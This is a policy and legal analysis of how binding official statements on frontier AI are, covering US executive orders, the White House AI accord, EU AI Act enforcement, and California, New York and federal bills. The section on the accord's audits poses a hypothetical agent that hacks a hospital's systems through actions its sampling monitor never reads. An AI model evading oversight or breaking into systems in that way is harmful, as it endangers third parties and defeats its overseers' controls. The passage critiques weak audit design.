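Amodei's principles and OpenAI's request for national rules both depend on officials, since only a government can make testing mandatory. Officials make statements in many forms, from social media posts to treaties, and a statement's legal form largely determines whether the government has to act on it.

### Seven forms of official statement

This table ranks American official statements roughly from the easiest for the government to abandon to the hardest.

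| Form | Who can issue it | Who can revoke it | How fast | Can a private party rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech or post | Any official | The speaker or a superior | At once | Almost never |
| Press release | An agency or the White House | The same office | At once | Almost never |
| Guidance | The agency that applies the law | The agency, usually without consulting the public | Days or weeks | A little, for example to show that it had no fair warning of a stricter reading |
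| Executive order | The president | The president or a successor | A day | Rarely, since most orders state that they create no enforceable rights |
| Regulation | An agency that Congress has empowered | The agency, Congress or a court | Often a year or more | Yes, while it is in force |
| Consent order | An agency or court, with the company's agreement | The agency or court | Usually months | The company can, but outsiders usually can't |
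| Treaty | The president, with two thirds of the Senate | In practice the president, after any notice the treaty requires | Often six months to a year | Only if courts can apply it directly or Congress has passed a law to carry it out |

The ranking is based on how durable each statement is, not how many people it affects. An executive order can change what thousands of officials do the next day, while a consent order, which settles an agency's case against a company, normally applies only to that company.

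Regulations are slow to issue and slow to repeal because an agency ordinarily has to publish a draft, invite comments and answer the important ones, then repeat the process to withdraw the rule. An agency can issue or withdraw guidance without these steps. Marcum (2026), in *How The Senate Can Make the GOOD Act Great*, argues that guidance has "de facto regulatory effects" anyway, presumably because companies would rather follow it than fight the agency that wrote it. Guidance may therefore be a better predictor of what companies will do this year than of the agency's position after an election.

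A regulator can set aside even a consent order when its policy changes. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce customer reviews, of giving its users the means to deceive people, and Rytr accepted a consent order that banned it from selling a review-writing service. About a year later, in December 2025, the commission, under new leadership, set the order aside and cited the Trump administration's AI Action Plan among its reasons.

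### Relying on an official's word

Estoppel is a legal rule that stops someone from going back on a statement after another person has reasonably relied on it. American courts apply it to private parties but almost never to the federal government. The leading case is *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a retired navy welder with a disability pension, asked navy personnel staff how much he could earn without losing it. They gave him an out-of-date rule and form. He took extra work and lost six months' pension, worth $3,993.

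The Supreme Court ruled against him. Under the Constitution, money may leave the Treasury only as Congress has authorised, and an official's mistake cannot change a statute. The court left open whether estoppel might succeed in a case that didn't involve a payment, but noted that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed.

Suppose a federal official emails Northmere that its model M4 doesn't need a test that a statute requires. Northmere would still have to run the test, though a court might spare it a penalty for the period when it had no fair warning. American law also gives some weight to reliance when the government changes a policy. In 2020 the Supreme Court overturned the government's decision to end a programme that protected people from deportation if they had been brought to the country as children, partly because officials had not considered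 how those people had relied on it. But the ruling only required the government to reconsider, and the government could still have ended the programme if it had given better reasons.

British courts sometimes enforce the promise itself, under the doctrine of legitimate expectations. Pamela Coughlan, who was severely disabled, moved out of a hospital in 1993 because her health authority promised that she could live in a new unit, Mardon House, for as long as she chose. In 1998 the authority decided to close Mardon House, mainly because of the cost. The Court of Appeal held in *R v North and East Devon Health Authority, ex parte Coughlan* (1999) that breaking the promise would be so unfair that it would be an abuse of power. The court gave weight to the fact that the authority had made a clear promise to a few people about something very important to them. A minister who tells a conference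 that Britain will regulate AI lightly has not made that kind of promise.

EU law applies the doctrine to legislation as well. In *Mulder* (1988), a Dutch farmer had taken a Community payment to stop delivering milk for five years. When he was ready to start again in 1984, new rules based each farmer's quota on the milk sold in 1983, and he had sold none. The Court of Justice held the rules invalid so far as they left farmers like him with no quota, because the Community had encouraged them to stop. Under later cases, assurances must be precise, unconditional and consistent, and come from an authorised source. An assurance that contradicts the law doesn't count, so Richmond might have lost under EU law too.

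### Washington's orders and remarks

Since 2023, the US executive has mostly issued its main statements on AI in forms that a president can cancel alone. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models report their training plans and safety test results to the government. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. The public lost a source of official knowledge about dangerous models, and nobody outside the government had a right to keep the reporting requirement in place.

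Three days later Trump signed his own order. Its stated policy was to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI, according to the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. In July 2025, an AI Action Plan called for removing onerous regulations, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

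Trump made similar remarks in September 2026. Axios reported that he rejected guardrails for AI, saying the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". At the end of the month he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. These remarks changed no law, and Trump could contradict them the next day, but they still help legislators judge which bills he is likely to sign or veto.

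His administration had meanwhile started to examine the most powerful models. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order from June, Trump declared that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but the order also set up a voluntary framework for developers. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury were to develop a secret benchmark that the NSA would use to decide which new models count as frontier models. A developer that has joined can ask whether a model it is working on is likely to qualify. Otherwise it might underestimate the model and break its commitment by releasing it.

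The benchmark is secret, so outsiders can't tell which models the commitment covers. Companies also can't follow or rely on a rule they haven't seen. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reported in August that the White House had met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to end confusion about how it regulated frontier models, and that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy.

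When Trump's remarks conflict with the June order, the order is the better guide to what federal agencies will do, because their staff have to carry it out until he revokes it.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed a joint pledge at the White House. The executives were Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which describes four layers of control.

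| Layer | What each company is to do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways | Which tests to use, and what result is too dangerous |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | Whether the team can stop a release |
| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work as intended | Who the outsider is, how often they look, and whether anyone publishes the findings |
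| Board committee | Receive the teams' and auditors' reports and ensure that problems are fixed | What makes a director independent |

The companies are responsible for all four layers, and they also agreed to meet to establish standards and best practices. Trump signed the Accord too, but its published terms give the government nothing to do. The closest it comes to promising regulation is the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which commits neither Trump nor Congress. The companies made a firmer commitment, agreeing that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires these steps.

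The promised audit is narrower than it may sound. The government does not appoint the auditor, and the Accord sets no common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The auditor checks whether the controls operate as intended, but the company decides what that means, and its own board receives the report. Suppose Northmere designs a monitor that reads one in every hundred of its agents' actions. An auditor could truthfully report that the monitor works as intended, even if an agent breaks into a hospital's computers through actions the monitor doesn't read. A good auditor would probably object to the design too, but Northmere could hire one who checked only whether the monitor worked as designed.

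When a reporter asked whether the Accord was binding, Trump answered, "I think it's morally binding," according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. House Speaker Mike Johnson called it a "statement of principles". A moral obligation gives people grounds to blame a company that breaks it, but it does not create a legal duty. If Meta never hired an auditor, no customer, rival or official could sue it for breaking the Accord.

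Two other pressures could push signatories to keep the Accord. A signatory that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor would risk liability for deception, as it would for other false public statements. A president can also punish companies informally, as the administration's treatment of Anthropic earlier in 2026 suggests. But he can also punish a company that has kept the Accord or spare one that has broken it, so this power is a poor substitute for a specific penalty for breaking it.

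The signatures are weak evidence about the companies. They were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before, according to the Associated Press report in WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. An insincere company would have had little reason to refuse, especially with the president in the room. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A refusal would be informative, but they may not have been asked.

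People disagreed about whether self-policing could be enough. Zuckerberg called the Accord a "significant positive step", while Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Amodei said at the event that how to address those risks was "still under discussion", which suggests that at least one signatory did not think the Accord had settled the matter. Soft law, meaning rules without legal force, can help while legislators learn about a technology. But that month the Federation of American Scientists warned in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) that treating soft law as permanent could produce a decade of voluntary commitments and "no enforceable accountability".

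The executive order Trump signed the same day has legal force inside the government, unlike the Accord, which companies are free to ignore. The order requires federal agencies, as far as the law permits, to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in their letters, websites and other non-statutory documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

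### Clayton's task force and the December deadlines

At the signing, Trump talked of naming about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force in a social media post and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The other leaders are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the group's first tasks are to review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and failures, and to report within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027, on AI's risks and what role the government should play.

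Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* observes that the Force coordinates agencies and is not a conventional regulator. A president can create such a group with a post because it needs no new powers to hold meetings and write a report. Without new powers, it can't fine a company or halt a model by itself. Any legal authority would have to come from its members' own agencies. For instance, the FTC Act lets Ferguson's commission investigate deception, but it doesn't give the Force that power.

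The Force is also unlikely to propose slowing American developers down, because Clayton's stated priority is for the country to be first. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, arguing that being first would make the country better able to deal with the dangers. The Force could still favour audits and incident reports.

Officials from the Force met the six companies on 3 December, the first published step towards carrying out the Accord. The White House then announced dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have an independent board committee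 meet to review compliance.

These dates make the Accord easier to check, since an outsider can ask on 1 January who the auditor is. But the Accord is no more enforceable than before, because the White House issued the dates in a press statement about a voluntary pledge. The companies "agreed" to hire auditors but only "will aim" to hold the board meeting, so a company that misses the second date can say that it tried. None of the deadlines had arrived at the time of the meeting, and more than two months after the signing, the companies' collective progress was mainly this timetable.

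### What signing the EU's Code of Practice does

The EU also has a voluntary text on frontier models, alongside a statute. The AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. They must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The voluntary text, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, describes how to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

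A company that signs the Code can rely on it to show that it complies with the Act, but it must also carry out the Code's measures, and it doesn't get immunity. A company that refuses has the same duties under the Act and must persuade the Commission that it meets them in some other way. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Neither choice removed a legal obligation. OpenAI signed, but its duties come from the Act.

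The Code is not a contract, and failing to follow one of its measures is not automatically an offence. The Commission would have to show a breach of the Act. But when it sets a fine, the Act requires it to take into account the company's commitments under the Code.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, although the EU had just postponed separate duties for high-risk systems. The Commission can demand documents, examine a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than SB 53's maximum for a violation. If a provider under scrutiny offers to take particular measures against a systemic risk,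 the Commission can also make the offer binding by a formal decision, much as the FTC does with a consent order.

The Commission does not appear to have announced any fine under these powers by early December 2026. It is harder for outsiders to know whether it has demanded documents, because it does not have to publish such requests. Four months would be very fast for a fine, since the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. In its case against Musk's platform X under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings in December 2023 and took almost two years to impose a fine of €120 million.

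The Commission also assured signatories that for the first year it would treat those that had not yet fully carried out the Code as acting in good faith, and that it would enforce the Act in full from August 2026. This committed the Commission to little, because it couldn't fine anyone during that year. But the assurance may still matter if the Commission later tries to fine a signatory for a gap in its paperwork from late 2025. The company could argue that it had a legitimate expectation of leniency, because the assurance came from the authority in charge and covered a definite period. The same argument would fail for a gap from late 2026, after that period had ended.

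### When one official can bind a state

A spoken promise from one state to another can be legally binding. In July 1919 Denmark asked Norway not to oppose its claim to the whole of Greenland, having indicated that it would not oppose Norway's claim to Spitsbergen. Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, told the Danish envoy that his government "would not make any difficulties in the settlement of this question". Norway occupied part of eastern Greenland in 1931, and Denmark sued. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that Ihlen's answer bound Norway because he gave it as foreign minister on his government's behalf, in reply to a foreign diplomat's request, on a matter within his responsibilities.

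In the *Nuclear Tests* cases (1974), the International Court of Justice held that a state's public declaration, made with the intention of being bound, is binding even if no other state accepts it or gives anything in return. Australia and New Zealand had sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and two of his ministers said publicly that France would finish its 1974 series and then test only underground. The court dismissed the cases because these statements legally bound France to do what the applicants wanted. France was bound only by what it had declared. When it resumed underground tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the court to reopen its case and lost, because the 1974 judgment had dealt only with atmospheric tests.

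The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drew up ten Guiding Principles from such cases in 2006. They are not themselves a treaty, but they give a usable test:

- **Speaker.** Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can always bind their state. Other officials can do so only within their own fields.
- **Intention.** The declaration must be public and show a will to be bound, which a court judges from its content, the circumstances and how other states reacted.
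- **Clarity.** The terms must be clear and specific, and a court reads doubtful ones narrowly.

A state may not arbitrarily revoke a binding declaration, particularly if others have relied on it. It also cannot impose obligations on another state without that state's consent.

The test of intention excludes many political statements. In 1975 Mali's president told a journalist that his country would obey a mediation commission even if it drew the border with Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso) through Mali's own capital. A chamber of the International Court of Justice decided in 1986 that this created no obligation. The two countries could have made an ordinary agreement if they had wanted to be bound, and nothing suggested Mali meant the interview to replace one. Trump's vow never to "stifle" AI would fail the test for similar reasons, and it is also too vague to apply.

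### Two accounts of the US–China dialogue

After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, the two governments gave separate accounts of the result. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. The United States said both sides had agreed to the term. The next day, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, and Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the new term.

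The two names are compatible in practice, because one meeting between the same officials would fit both. But the governments seem to disagree about whether China agreed to the American term or only acknowledged it politely. The American statement can't settle this, because the United States can't speak for China.

Both governments meet the speaker test if the announcements reported what their presidents had promised each other. Their intention to be bound is doubtful, because nothing in the reported wording shows that either meant to take on a legal duty, and two states that want one can easily sign a common text, as the Mali case suggests. On clarity, the date for the next exchange is specific, but the incident channel is less so unless the governments also agreed which incidents to report and how soon. For now, the announcements are best read as a political commitment to talk. If either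 side failed to attend, the other could complain but would probably have no legal claim. Neither account, as reported, obliges anyone to train models more slowly or more safely.

### Silence from a regulator

A regulator's inaction is weak evidence of permission, although companies and commentators sometimes treat it that way. The regulator may have too few staff, have other priorities, or be gathering evidence in secret. According to Axios, the FTC had been investigating AI companies for weeks before an official confirmed it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that courts should generally not review an agency's decision to leave a possible violation alone, reasoning that such a decision reflects the agency's resources and priorities as well as its view of the law.

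A regulator's silence may be only weak evidence that a company's conduct is lawful. If an observer thinks Northmere's conduct is equally likely to be lawful or unlawful, how much a year of silence should change that estimate depends on how often the regulator acts publicly on violations within a year. Assume the regulator will certainly say nothing if the conduct is lawful, and has a 10% chance of acting within the year if it is unlawful. By Bayes' rule, a year of silence then raises the estimate that the conduct is lawful from 50% to about 53%. If the regulator acted on 90% of violations within a year, the same silence would raise it to about 91%. For laws as new as SB 53 or the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, there is hardly any record of how quickly regulators act.

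A regulator's delay doesn't normally cancel the violation either. The federal government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, which is long enough for a new president to appoint officials with different priorities. A company that wants more protection than the regulator's silence gives can ask for a written opinion, though Richmond lost six months of his pension despite having a written form from the navy.

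## What legislatures commit to, and how they reverse it

A statute is the firmest way for a government to commit a developer to a safety measure, because it takes precedence over anything an official says about it. But the legislature that passed it can amend, postpone or repeal it, and before it passes, hundreds of members may make incompatible statements about what it will require.

### Why a legislature has no single intention

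The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued in his 1992 article "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It'" that majority voting may not combine members' preferences into anything consistent enough to count as what Congress wants. His objection also applies to news reports about AI, which often say that Congress "wants" to regulate it.

Suppose a three-member legislature is choosing between licences for powerful models, outside audits, and published reports. Member C distrusts private auditors, so prefers either of the other options.

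| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Licences | Audits | Reports |
| B | Audits | Reports | Licences |
| C | Reports | Licences | Audits |

A and C prefer licences to audits, so licences win that vote by two to one. Audits beat reports, with the votes of A and B. But reports beat licences, with the votes of B and C. Each option loses to another, so the order of voting decides the result. If the chair puts audits against reports first and the winner against licences, the legislature chooses licences. If the chair puts licences against audits first, reports win the second vote. As long as members vote sincerely, the chair can get any of the three options by leaving it until the last vote.

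Preferences don't always form such a circle. If every member judged the options only by how strict they were and preferred those closer to their own ideal, the middle member's favourite would beat every other option. Even then, the majority would have agreed only on a text, possibly for different reasons.

Many legal scholars accept Shepsle's conclusion. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, finds the same doubt about legislative intent in schools of interpretation that otherwise disagree. Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, agrees that Congress has no collective intention but doesn't think its members' differences are the reason, since companies and other groups can act together despite such differences. He thinks the reason is that Congress does not delegate authority as a company does. OpenAI's board can authorise Altman to state the company's position, but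 Congress has not authorised any member to state what it meant by a law.

Judges still consult committee reports and debates when a statute is unclear. Lawrence Solan lists the main objections: nobody enacted those documents, they often conflict, they don't represent every member's views, and someone may have planted a remark in them to influence a court later.

### From a speech to a statute in force

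A legislature's texts differ in how many people have agreed to them.

| Text | Who has agreed to it | What it tells a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Member's speech | One member | How that member may vote |
| Committee report | Usually most of one committee | Which proposals have organised support |
| Resolution | One chamber, or both | The majority's opinion, usually with no legal duty |
| Passed bill | A majority of each chamber | The exact wording of a duty that the executive may still veto |
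| Signed statute | The legislature and the executive | A duty that starts on a known date unless the legislature changes it first |
| Statute in force | The legislature and the executive | A duty now |

Names can mislead here. An American joint resolution, for example, can become law, because the president signs it like a bill.

Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September 2026, "We need to get Jay's legislation done", referring to a safety bill sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). From this, developers could learn how one of the House's 435 members was likely to vote, and that the bill had some support in both parties.

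### Binding a later legislature

William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that acts of Parliament cannot limit the power of later parliaments. American courts follow a similar rule for ordinary statutes. If a legislature passed a law in 2026 that prohibited its own repeal before 2040, a majority in 2028 could still repeal it.

Constitutions are the main exception. Congress cannot abolish free speech by statute, however large its majority. California's constitution also prevents legislators from changing a statute that voters passed by initiative, unless voters approve the change or the initiative allows it.

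Contracts and vested rights, meaning rights that someone has fully acquired, limit legislatures too. In 1795 Georgia's legislators, many of whom had taken bribes, sold a huge area of land to private companies. A new legislature cancelled the sale the next year. The US Supreme Court held in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) that Georgia could not take the land from later buyers who had not known about the bribes.

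A government can sometimes break a contract if it pays compensation. In the 1980s federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting rules. Congress withdrew the rules in 1989, and in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Supreme Court held the government liable for breach of contract. An AI developer would rarely have such a claim, because a legislature that regulates a business doesn't normally promise to keep the rules the same. The public has no vested right to strict rules either.

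In practice, statutes are protected by being hard to repeal. A federal repeal has to pass the House, overcome a likely Senate filibuster, which takes 60 of 100 votes, and get the president's signature. Companies that have already paid to comply may oppose repeal because it would help competitors that haven't. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date, shifts the advantage to the law's opponents, who then only need to block its renewal.

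Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in "Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal" (2002) that legislatures should be free to bind their successors by statute, within constitutional limits. Legislatures already constrain their successors when they borrow money, build dams or sign contracts, and Posner and Vermeule saw no good reason to treat an entrenched statute differently. Entrenchment could also solve the problem Kydland and Prescott described, because people would believe a promise that the next majority could not cancel.

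John C. Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky replied in 2003 that entrenchment would let a temporary majority take away power that the Constitution gives to each elected Congress. The comparison with dams is also imperfect, because a later legislature can vote to demolish an unwanted dam if it accepts the cost, whereas entrenchment would remove its power to vote for the change.

AI is a poor subject for entrenchment because the facts change quickly. Suppose Congress required licences for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and required a two-thirds vote in each chamber to change that threshold. Developers would take the rule seriously. But if a new method produced equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing, just over a third of one chamber could keep the outdated threshold in place. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a state department is asked to recommend updates to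 the law's definitions every year.

### California's four bills

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful AI models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill would have required developers to have safety protocols and a way to shut a model down completely before they began training it. They would also have had to hire independent auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties could have reached 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation, or $20 million for a model that cost $200 million to train, and 30% for later violations.

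Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The legislature could have overridden him with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it had not overridden a veto in more than forty years. A developer that had treated the passed bill as settled law would have prepared for duties that never took effect.

California continued to pursue AI regulation after the veto. Newsom asked for rules based on evidence about how AI was developing and set up a working group, which reported in June 2025. A developer reading his statement could conclude that he had rejected this particular bill and that another would probably follow.

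Senator Scott Wiener introduced the next bill, SB 53, on 7 January 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The Senate passed it 37 to 0, and an Assembly committee backed a version of it 10 to 0. Legislators then weakened it to meet opponents' concerns. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a second hearing on 11 September, lists the changes.

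| | Earlier drafts | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Annual revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Changes to which companies are covered | The attorney general could make them by regulation | The legislature decides, with yearly advice from a state department |
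| Risk assessments of models used internally | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |

The unanimous votes were not on the final text, so they revealed little about how much regulation the members would accept. Endorsements can also go out of date when a bill is amended. According to the analysis, some groups might not have had time to revise their positions, because the latest amendments were printed only the week before.

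SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it from January 2026. Legislators considered compulsory audits but removed them from the bill. *A Decision Theory of Statutory Interpretation* proposes that later decisions about a bill's text should override earlier ones. On this principle, a court should give little weight to a speech that praised the audits before legislators removed them.

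The statute's findings also state that smaller companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". This is a warning to small developers that their exemption may not be permanent, though it creates no duty and does not commit the next legislature.

In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on who may check AI systems. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the state to approve private bodies that would certify AI models. It would also have given developers that chose to be certified some protection from lawsuits, but legislators dropped that provision while revising the bill. AB 1405 began as a plan to make AI auditors register with the state and to let the public report misconduct by auditors.

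As first proposed, neither bill required developers to hire an auditor. But the lack of auditors a legislature could trust had been a practical argument against requiring audits. A developer could reasonably conclude that the audit requirement removed from SB 53 had become more likely to return, though no future legislature has to restore it.

### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

While California was revising SB 53, Congress was considering whether to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. A second attempt to block state regulation, through a defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

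The Senate's 99 to 1 vote to remove the moratorium on state AI laws showed that almost no senator would defend it that day, but it was weak evidence of how they would vote on a narrower preemption clause joined to federal safety rules. Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter, voted to remove it after a compromise he had negotiated with Senator Marsha Blackburn collapsed and the outcome was no longer in doubt. Others objected to its ten-year length, or to preempting state laws without passing federal ones. In March 2026, Blackburn released a draft that would displace state laws only where they conflicted with it, as Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* explains.

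In December 2025, President Trump tried another way to block state AI laws, signing an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the order also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and by June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so developers still had to comply with SB 53 when it took effect in January 2026.

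### New York and Illinois

The order did not stop other states from legislating either. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted while the bill awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's decision.

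New York governors can negotiate chapter amendments, which are changes that the legislature agrees to make after the governor signs a bill. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order, on condition of such changes, and the legislature passed them in 2026. The amendments removed the ban on dangerous releases, brought the Act closer to SB 53, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the ban in the text Hochul signed never took effect. A signed New York statute may therefore be provisional if the governor has announced an agreement to amend it.

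Illinois also enacted a frontier safety law, SB 315. Each additional state law weakens the claim that the order would deter states, but also gives companies another reason to ask Congress for a single set of rules.

### The federal bills in December 2026

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models, but not how people use them. In return, large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and could have faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation that lasted a month could have cost $30 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million.

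The draft had an author from each party, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, Tech Times reported. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Both the preemption and the audits would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them. Preemption normally suspends a state law without repealing it, so SB 53's rules could have taken effect again when the federal ones expired. If Congress had passed the draft in January 2027, a company planning a model for 2030 would not have known which rules to expect.

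The sponsors split the draft into separate bills and put its safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Trahan (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The House Science Committee approved eleven other bills that month, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, Saxena reported. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined bill in December.

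The elections of 3 November changed what a federal law might look like. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only less strict state laws, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

Suppose federal law required a company such as Northmere to have an audit every year, and a state required one every six months. The July version would displace the state's rule, so Northmere would need one audit a year. Under Trahan's version, it would need two.

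Neither version binds anyone yet. Bills that have not become law lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless it passes in the next few weeks. The new Democratic majority will have 56 senators, four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, and it cannot override a presidential veto without Republican votes in both chambers. Democrats' promises to regulate AI are therefore better evidence of what the House will pass in 2027 than of what developers will have to do.

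### How the EU postponed its high-risk duties

The European Union's 2024 AI Act set duties for high-risk AI, such as systems that select job applicants or assess people's credit. The EU later delayed these duties. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and similar duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, from 2 August 2027.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. It postponed that deadline by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

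A postponed duty stays in law, so legislators can still say they support it. The explanation about standards was plausible, since it is hard to test a product against an unfinished standard. The same law also banned AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent, so the EU was not only loosening its rules. But companies that had waited lost nothing, while those that had prepared for August 2026 had spent money earlier than they needed to.

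A company deciding whether to prepare early for the new date might estimate that early preparation costs 4 and a last-minute rush costs 6. If the EU changes the law again, the early work becomes useless and the company has to spend another 4 later. If the chance of another change is *p*, preparing early costs 4 + 4*p* on average. Waiting costs 6 if the law stays the same and 4 if it changes, or 6 − 2*p* on average. Waiting is therefore cheaper whenever *p* is above one third.

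These numbers are invented, but they show how one delay can lead to another. If the first delay raises companies' estimate of *p* above a third, most of them will wait. In late 2027 the legislature will find that few companies are ready, which is an argument for postponing again. It will face the same choice as the government in Kydland and Prescott's example after people have built on the flood plain. Finished standards would be the best evidence that the December 2027 date will hold, since they would remove the reason the Commission gave for moving it.

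### Britain's missing frontier AI bill

The British government has never introduced a duty on frontier developers, so it has had none to postpone. The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised safety through "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). Labour won a large majority that July.

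Two weeks later the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for Parliament, used weaker words. It promised only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The speech named a cyber security bill, which later reached Parliament, but it did not name an AI bill. TechRadar's *New UK Government unveils bills for AI, Cybersecurity and Resilience* still treated the speech as announcing an AI bill.

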